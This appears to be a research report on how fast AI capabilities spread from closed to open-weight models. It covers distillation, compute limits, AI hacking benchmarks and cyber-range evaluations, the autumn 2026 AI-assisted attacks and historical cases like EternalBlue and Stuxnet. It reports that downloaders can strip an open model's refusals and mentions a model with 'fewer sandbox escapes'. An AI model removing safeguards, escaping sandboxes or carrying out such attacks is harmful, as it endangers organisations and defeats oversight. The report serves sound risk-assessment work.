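Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers cannot see. One plausible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that these developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert presumes that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American labs do, because they need to look as if they are close behind the leaders. He also thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to that alone, because their models are strong.

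Open-weight models trail by more on unusual tasks. Lambert says they are very far behind on WeirdML, which tests models on unfamiliar programming problems, and on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Epoch AI reports that they trailed by about seven months on its test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and the lag on hacking tests is similar. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 had beaten it on their tests. They attribute this largely to the limits of benchmarks and partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

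Missing test results, by contrast, can make the lag look too long. Epoch AI can't place a model on the index until it has enough results, and in October 2025 it lacked them for some of the newest open-weight models. It warned that the gap then probably looked larger than it was. On balance, the published lags are still probably too short, because missing results usually arrive within months, while a lab can keep a model private for as long as it likes.

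### Downloading a model and running it

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, which are specialised AI chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, that would cost about $140,000 a month. A company, a government or a successful criminal group can afford that, but few individuals can.

People who can't run an open-weight model themselves can pay a hosting company to run it. Fireworks, one such company, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Hosting makes open-weight models widely usable, but a host can watch for misuse and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Someone who wants no supervision has to find a careless host or get the chips to run the model themselves.

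In August 2025 Epoch AI found that small open-weight models running on a gaming PC, with a single graphics card costing under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from July 2025 scored 53 on an Artificial Analysis index, against 52 for OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

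The lag to home computers may also have grown since then. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that a single card of that type would match GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model of mid-2026, in roughly 18 months. By yaroslavvb's figures, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the closed GPT-5.4. If the forecast is right, home computers will match GPT-5.4 more than a year and a half after its release. This is one person's forecast, but it covers agents that write software, which may be harder to shrink than models that answer exam questions.

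### How followers keep up

Most developers of leading open-weight models have far less computing power than the closed labs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). These open-weight developers stay within months of the leaders partly because they make their own discoveries, but mostly because it costs less to reproduce a capability than to develop it first.

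Some of the saving comes from methods that others have published or shown to work. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less computing. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much computing as o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. As with GPT-3, once rivals know that something works, they know where to put their effort. They still have to work out how to do it, and MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

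Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, but they move both to and from the leading labs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around $350,000 a year, while DeepSeek pays the equivalent of $100,000 to $200,000. Epoch AI therefore doubts that staff changing jobs favours the trailing labs much.

Labs that trail the leaders also pay less for training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practices tasks and a program checks whether it has completed them. Much of a modern model's skill comes from this practice. Lambert reports that leading American labs pay very large sums for new environments, and that followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount.

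Distillation can save more than any of these, because the follower gets worked solutions that the leader's model had to discover through expensive trial and error. In 2025 DeepSeek used DeepSeek-R1's answers to train smaller models that Alibaba had published. The largest of them, with 32 billion weights, then scored 62 percent on a test of graduate-level science, against 72 percent for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 34 percent. The training used only around four billion tokens, compared with trillions in an ordinary training run.

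### The dispute over distillation

Chinese companies' use of American models' outputs to train their own, known as distillation, became a diplomatic issue in 2026. Early in the year, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. An unnamed US official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

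Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in talks in July as a standard technique. Labs everywhere do distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the practice is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, so distilling their models for that purpose breaks a contract. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several.

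The importance of distillation is disputed. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence and from patchy evidence, that it can reduce the computing needed for a broadly capable model severalfold, but less than tenfold. The saving varies greatly by subject. In the R1 experiment, it was severalfold for science questions but more than a hundredfold for mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as that experiment needed.

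Lambert thinks the focus on distillation overlooks that a model also has to learn from its own trial and error in environments. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, predicted that changes such as new regulation of distillation would not determine how far apart open and closed models are. The investment firm Sequoia Capital gives distillation more weight. Its *America’s Open-Model Paradox* accepts that Chinese labs have excellent researchers and strong models of their own, but argues that distillation shortens the costly last stretch between a strong model and a near-frontier one. It expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive without ending it.

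Nobody has measured how many months distillation has gained Chinese labs. Sequoia believes it explains a meaningful share of their advantage over American developers of open models. That advantage was about three months in December, according to Raschka's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. But Moonshot and Amazon differ in many other ways, so only part of the three months can be due to distillation. The US official's claim that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed therefore goes beyond the public evidence. A better test will come if American labs manage to block distillation, because Chinese models that depended on it should then fall further behind within a release or two.

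### What could lengthen the lag

Chips are the most obvious limit on Chinese developers. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while US export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy and China's own chip production lags. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and Tang Jie of Z.ai has said it may be "actually widening". Smuggled or rented chips could offset some of the chip shortage. The leaders can also use more copies of better models to speed up their research, which would widen the gap even if the difference in chips stayed the same.

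Open-weight labs may also run short of money, because a company earns less from a model it gives away. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight labs to have trouble raising funds as early as the end of 2026. The effect on their models would appear three to nine months later.

Closed labs can lengthen the lag by keeping their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, because followers can't distil models they can't use. This has a limited effect on what followers learn by other means. It also makes the published lag less informative, since a lag that counts only released models would miss the widening.

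China could also restrict its own exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but it exempts technology already public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. If officials approved licences routinely, the controls would probably delay new open-weight models only slightly. But officials could also refuse a licence, and might do so for a model with dangerous abilities.

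Open release depends on a few companies' willingness to continue it. Meta's Llama models were once the best anyone could download, but the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was also moving toward closed releases. If no Chinese company had published its weights, Ergo would probably have been the best open-weight model on 3 December, and the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93.

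## AI hacking ability since Claude Mythos Preview

Open-weight models trail closed models by more on hacking than on general tests. This gap became more important in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better at hacking than earlier models. Both are closed, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model.

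### The April jump

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains that Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. This was a defender-first release, in which selected defenders get a capability before everyone else. Participants included Mozilla, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

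The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". The model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year earlier, no model could complete any of them.

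AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16.

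GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. It matched Mythos Preview on several other tests, and sceptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. But some of those tests, including AISI's first, had used an early version of Mythos Preview. In May AISI reported that the version given to Glasswing's participants had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had got through, in three of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

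Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months. The difference between the two models was hard to see at first because both scored near the maximum on many of the older benchmarks.

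Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had used before.

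Mythos Preview did make the work easier. It raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, so people spent less time checking its findings. One source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said Mythos Preview could find more with a weaker prompt, whereas earlier models needed detailed instructions.

The ability to find flaws and the ability to build exploits may have spread at different speeds. A startup called AISLE claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program. The ability to build exploits was not publicly available in April, but if AISLE is right, part of the ability to find flaws already was.

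### AISI's comparison in July

In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open-weight and closed models. It covers two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released in June.

AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking apart a program to see how it works. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as two closed models that were four months older, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro, also open-weight, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that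 was five months older. The comparison at the expert level is rough because it rests on only eight tasks. But each open-weight model also matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

The open-weight models did less well on long attacks. Each had ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

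AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months. In its unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI gives less weight to the results from simulated networks because it has fewer. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan.

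The open-weight models were also cheaper:

| Model | One attempt at a simulated network | One narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The figures for narrow tasks compare Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro, using only tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. All the figures use developers' advertised prices, so actual costs may differ. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 71 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help only if V4-Pro sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

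AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. But its simulated networks had no security staff, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had caught up only with closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before the April jump. AISI warned that this does not predict whether later open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

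### CAISI's more cautious reading

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of four months. But CAISI stressed that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest American models.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
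|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a complete exploit. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

"Four months behind" and "less than half of Mythos Preview's score" are both accurate because the best closed models improved so much between February and June. A lag in months can stay the same, or even shrink, while the gap in capability grows.

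Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found in June that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported. This is compatible with CAISI's much more cautious conclusion if open-weight models were closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

The gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models was probably smaller for attackers than CAISI's scores suggest. CAISI tested the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks, and anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals.

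### Who has caught up with Mythos Preview?

On CAISI's scores, GPT-5.5 was roughly level with Mythos Preview at capture-the-flag challenges but clearly behind at building exploits. OpenAI had certainly caught up by the autumn. On 23 October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave these scores on Epoch AI's hacking index:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
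| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 171 |

Another company therefore replicated the capability within six and a half months of Anthropic's announcement, or much sooner if GPT-5.5 counts as comparable.

No open-weight model had reached Mythos Preview's April level on Epoch AI's index by 23 October. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, was five points short, the same gap as between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Some scores on the index come from only a few tests, so a difference of this size is uncertain. The index does not support Lambert's October claim that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures".

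Conclusions based on individual tests could differ, depending on how hard the tests are. People have evaluated GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model tries to crash programs that have known flaws. Epoch AI had already judged in June that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated CyberGym, so an equal score would not show that GLM-5.3 had caught up. The harder tests of exploit-building and the simulated networks are better evidence, but the published comparisons on those cover GLM-5.2, which fell well short of Mythos Preview.

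The answer may have changed since October, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on general tests, came out on 4 November, 12 days after Epoch AI's figures. The lag from first demonstration to open release was more than 199 days, but its exact length is uncertain.

Barry estimated the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared with AISI's July estimate of four to seven. Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old, so the higher estimate does not mean that open-weight models had fallen further behind. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), 129 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the first closed model with a higher score. Measured on its announcement date, GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, much as GLM-5.2 had been on AISI's narrow tasks. An earlier study, which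 4o4 AI summarised, put another Z.ai model, GLM-5, 5.7 months behind.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to further training. The two came out about two months apart, so a developer that already has a strong base model can apparently improve the model's hacking ability quickly.

Mythos Preview arrived seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend, so at the old pace closed models would have reached its level in about November 2026. If open-weight models continued to trail that trend by four to seven months, they would reach that level between March and June 2027. This forecast is rough because Mythos Preview may have been anywhere from three to 13 months ahead of the trend. But an open-weight model that clearly matched it before March 2027 would suggest that the jump was easier to copy than ordinary progress.

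### The attacks of autumn 2026

In October, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) mentions two of them, PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code. Months earlier, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record.

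Many of these disclosures came from people trying to fix software, so a rise in disclosures does not necessarily mean a rise in attacks. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. By Google's count, however, exploitation had risen earlier in the year.

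Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says organisations in several sectors have reported attacks by people using agentic frameworks, programs that let a language model carry out an attack step by step. Security staff originally developed such programs to test their own defences. One was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

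The two statements can both be true. In November the NCSC added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. Attackers were using AI to find old mistakes, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection, which might previously have gone unnoticed for years. The surge in newly discovered flaws that autumn therefore need not have caused the rise in attacks.

This also means that the attacks did not need a model close to as capable as Mythos Preview. According to the NCSC, the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but let them work faster, more cheaply and more persistently. An older open-weight model may be good enough for that. If so, the date when an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview is weak evidence of when this kind of attack became practical.

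There is good evidence that attackers used AI, though not that they used it in most attacks. The evidence that they used open-weight models is weaker. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks to widely available frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to AI developers' own services, which generally means closed models. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers.

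The timing doesn't settle the question either. The rise began in September, soon after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, but closed models and the frameworks themselves were improving too. Criminals were already interested in open-weight models in June, when hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions, according to Axios. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios at the time that many of the AI-made exploits researchers had seen were not very good, because few attackers had the skill to use the models well. Ready-made frameworks would have reduced the skill needed. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment later showed that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits, but researchers ran that experiment.

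The use of open-weight models is also harder to detect, because when attackers run a model on their own machines, no company sees what they ask it to do. Published cases will therefore tend to understate the share of attacks that involve open-weight models. Better evidence would have to come from investigators who recover the attackers' files.

Defenders have the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such systems can fend off far more attacks than they cause. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. David Chismon of the NCSC has said that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term. However, the frameworks used in the attacks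 seen so far are noisy and easy to detect.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been a disaster?

In early October, Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He reasoned that GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its weights became public. He expected such a leak to lead to more attacks, but to accelerate existing dangers rather than create a new kind. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

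After the wave of disclosures, Lambert wrote on 30 October that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software. He also gave more credit to people who had warned of instability without predicting catastrophe. He does not think a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance settles the matter, because thieves regularly robbed such companies long before AI.

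The attacks the NCSC described in November fit Lambert's prediction of an acceleration fairly well. The NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

But GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened if everyone had got Mythos Preview's weights on 7 April. It scored lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. More importantly, it arrived four months after Project Glasswing began, and by then defenders had used Mythos Preview and other models to find and repair many flaws that attackers could have searched for in April. A quiet September may be partly due to the repairs that this delay allowed. Nobody knows how much they helped, because many organisations install repairs late and Glasswing covered only part of the world's software.

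A month is also a short time to judge by. Criminals used EternalBlue within weeks because the leaked tool worked without modification, but users of an open-weight model still have to find targets and build a system around the model. Lambert's early October verdict came before the NCSC reported its rise, although the rise had already begun.

### The hardest test so far

Closed models continued to improve while open-weight ones approached the April level. AISI built harder simulated networks after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, and on 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy. This network had stronger security controls than the earlier ones and, unlike them, no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security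 company SpecterOps.

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. In April, the best model completed the attack on a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. Less than eight months later, two models could reliably break into a much better defended one.

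AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off, so customers would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in its configuration gave the model a head start.

Evaluators still disagree about whether such models can beat a very well-defended target. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can either build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only the goal. OpenAI thinks both Astra models meet this standard, and AISI said its results support that view. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, though it could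 consistently find and exploit serious flaws in other targets.

One possible reason is that GPT-6 Astra often fails to stay hidden. It scored 52 percent on Irregular's evasion tests, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51, although it scored 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from Sol's 85. Such a model should do much better on an unmonitored network, as in AISI's test, than at a company whose staff respond to alarms. Many companies have no such staff. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), published in response to the Zero Energy results, warns that the models' progress changes the risk for every organisation.

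Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and reported that it was better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). In Epoch AI's October figures, GLM-5.3 scored five points below the model Anthropic had restricted in April and 11 points below the best closed models at the time.

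## What made some capabilities spread faster than others

The capabilities spread at very different speeds. Amateurs had a face-swapping app within three months of the first face-swapped videos, but almost 19 years passed before ordinary people used public-key encryption. The table gives the dates for 19 cases, with the number of months before (−) or after (+) the first demonstration in brackets. A question mark means there is no firm date. A dash means the capability skipped the stage or, as far as anyone knows, has not reached it.

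| Capability | Private discovery | First demonstration | Replication | Open release | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | Jan 1970 (−77) | June 1976 | May 1975 (−13) | 1991 (about +180) | Mar 1995 (+225) |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 (−192 or earlier) | 1990 | By 1990 (0) | – | – |
| Forging certificates with MD5 | ? | Dec 2008 | By Feb 2010 (+14) | ? | – |
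| SHA-1 collisions | ? | Feb 2017 | Jan 2020 (+35) | ? | – |
| Factoring numbers above 829 bits | ? | Sept 2026 | Sept 2026 (+0.5) | ? | – |
| AI labs' undisclosed findings on encryption | By Dec 2026 | – | ? | – | – |
| Stuxnet's USB-stick exploit | By July 2008 (−23) | June 2010 | ? | ? | By Aug 2010 (+2) |
| Stuxnet's sabotage of machinery | By Nov 2007 (−31) | June 2010 | Dec 2016 (+78) | – | – |
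| EternalBlue | By 2012 (−60 or earlier) | Apr 2017 | – | Apr 2017 (0) | May 2017 (+1) |
| DoublePulsar | By Mar 2016 (−12.5) | Apr 2017 | – | Apr 2017 (0) | May 2017 (+1) |
| Coruna | By Feb 2025 (−13) | Mar 2026 | – | 2026 (?) | End of 2025 (−2) |
| Face-swapped video | ? | Nov 2017 | – | Dec 2017 (+2) | Jan 2018 (+3) |
| Voice cloning | ? | June 2018 | June 2019 (+12) | June 2019 (+12) | ? |
| Images from text | ? | Apr 2022 | Aug 2022 (+4.5) | Aug 2022 (+4.5) | ? |
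| Video from text | ? | Feb 2024 | Dec 2024 (+9.5) | Dec 2024 (+9.5) | ? |
| GPT-2 | ? | Feb 2019 | June 2019 (+4) | Aug 2019 (+6) | ? |
| GPT-3 | Oct 2019 (−7) | May 2020 | Dec 2020 (+7) | May 2022 (+23) | ? |
| Reasoning models | ? | Sept 2024 | By Jan 2025 (+4.5) | Jan 2025 (+4.5) | ? |
| Hacking at Mythos Preview's level | Feb 2026 (−2), assumed | Apr 2026 | By Oct 2026 (+6.5) | None by 23 Oct 2026 (over +6.5) | – |

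Leaks count as open releases here. The Stuxnet rows start from the worm's discovery. The GPT-3 dates are Rethink Priorities' estimates. The open release counted for GPT-3 is OPT-175B, which only approved researchers could download.

### Five possible explanations

Capabilities that people could copy tended to spread faster than those they had to rebuild. Stuxnet allows an unusually fair comparison because outsiders got its USB-stick exploit and its sabotage code at the same time. Criminals were using the exploit within weeks, but the next attackers to sabotage machinery had to write their own code, which appeared six and a half years later. Copying was not always faster, however. A student rebuilt GPT-2 in about four months, while Coruna, a finished kit, took about ten months to get from a surveillance vendor's customer to criminals. A file spreads quickly only after its owner loses control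 of it. EternalBlue stayed with the NSA for over five years, then reached criminals within 18 days of the leak.

Publishing a method should also help a capability spread faster. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, came out four and a half months after OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, and some of its developers had published its method before then. OpenAI left the details of Sora out of its technical report, and an open video generator took twice as long to appear, though video also needs more computing power. Reasoning models don't fit this explanation. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1, yet DeepSeek came close to matching it about four months after the preview version appeared. An open equivalent of GPT-3 took 23 months, even though OpenAI had published a detailed paper on it.

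Followers can also learn from one another. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, so researchers at NVIDIA had to spend time developing an equivalent. They published it, and Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the makers of BLOOM all used it. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) calls this a "diffusion cascade". Each release of code, data or a smaller model makes the next model easier to build, even if the original developer publishes nothing more.

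Sometimes knowing that a capability is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. Few outsiders were looking for differential cryptanalysis, and it took at least 16 years to become public. The makers of Flame had a forged certificate within 14 months of one being forged publicly, but they may have started work before then. GPT-3 is a better example, because Google and DeepMind already had the means to build such a model. Cottier estimates that it arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected (range 5 to 17), mostly because OpenAI was willing to spend more on computing. News of a capability helps rivals most when it surprises them. But knowledge doesn't always lead to rapid spread. Every government knew from 2010 that malware could wreck machinery, yet the next known case came in 2016.

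GPT-2 and GPT-3 are the best-matched pair for testing whether scarce resources slow a capability's spread. Both are the same kind of model, and OpenAI announced them 15 months apart. Two students published a copy of GPT-2 using about $50,000 of computing, while an open equivalent of GPT-3 cost millions and took almost four times as long. Cottier reports that one of the students, Aaron Gokaslan, said a high-school student could train a model like GPT-2 with NVIDIA's code and enough money.

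Two code-breaking cases don't fit the pattern that capabilities spread more slowly when they need expensive equipment. Differential cryptanalysis took mainly thought, yet it stayed out of public view for at least 16 years. Anthropic beat the factoring record of 3 September 2026 after 16 days, using about 1,100 GPUs it already had. Expensive equipment hardly delays a rival who already owns it, though it slows the spread to everyone else. A better rival to GPT-3 appeared within seven months for the same reason.

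Deepfakes show the effect of demand most clearly, because people could use similar tools for different purposes. People used them to make sexual images of women from the first day, but prominent fakes aimed at voters came about six years later. Copying, publication and equipment can't explain most of that difference, since free face-swapping software had been available since 2017 and voice-cloning code since 2019. Demand was not enough to produce a SHA-1 collision quickly. Any spy who wanted to forge a signature would have valued one, and the theory was public in 2005, but the computing was so expensive that the first known collision came 12 years later.

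A capability spreads once its last missing requirement is met, so meeting any of the others may have no effect. PGP gave people strong encryption for free in 1991, but mass use came only with the web. In these cases, the last requirement was usually demand or a scarce resource. It was seldom the published method, because capable followers could often work that out themselves.

### Two theories about weapons

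Two theories from political science give reasons to expect military technology to spread slowly. According to the first, adoption capacity theory, an innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or if an organisation has to change a great deal to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz (2018) illustrates his theory with the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but was committed to battleships, and at first saw carriers as a way to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed, because launching and recovering aircraft while coordinating with other ships is so hard.

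Horowitz thought the cost of computing might limit who could train advanced AI to a few groups, but that a finished algorithm needs far less computing to run and spreads more easily. He also expected technology with commercial uses to spread faster than purely military technology, because companies in many countries have a reason to copy commercial technology. Later events fit this prediction well. Open-weight models come mostly from companies, while Stuxnet's sabotage code, probably the most purely military capability in the table, has the longest lag from demonstration to replication.

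The organisational part of the theory also explains the spread of some software. GCHQ invented public-key encryption but seems to have done little with it, much as the British navy missed the best use of the carrier. But a teenager can upload a classmate's photo to a nudify site without changing an organisation, and WhatsApp's billion users did not have to do anything when it switched on encryption. The theory better predicts how soon governments and gangs will manage complicated attacks than how soon individuals will use a finished product.

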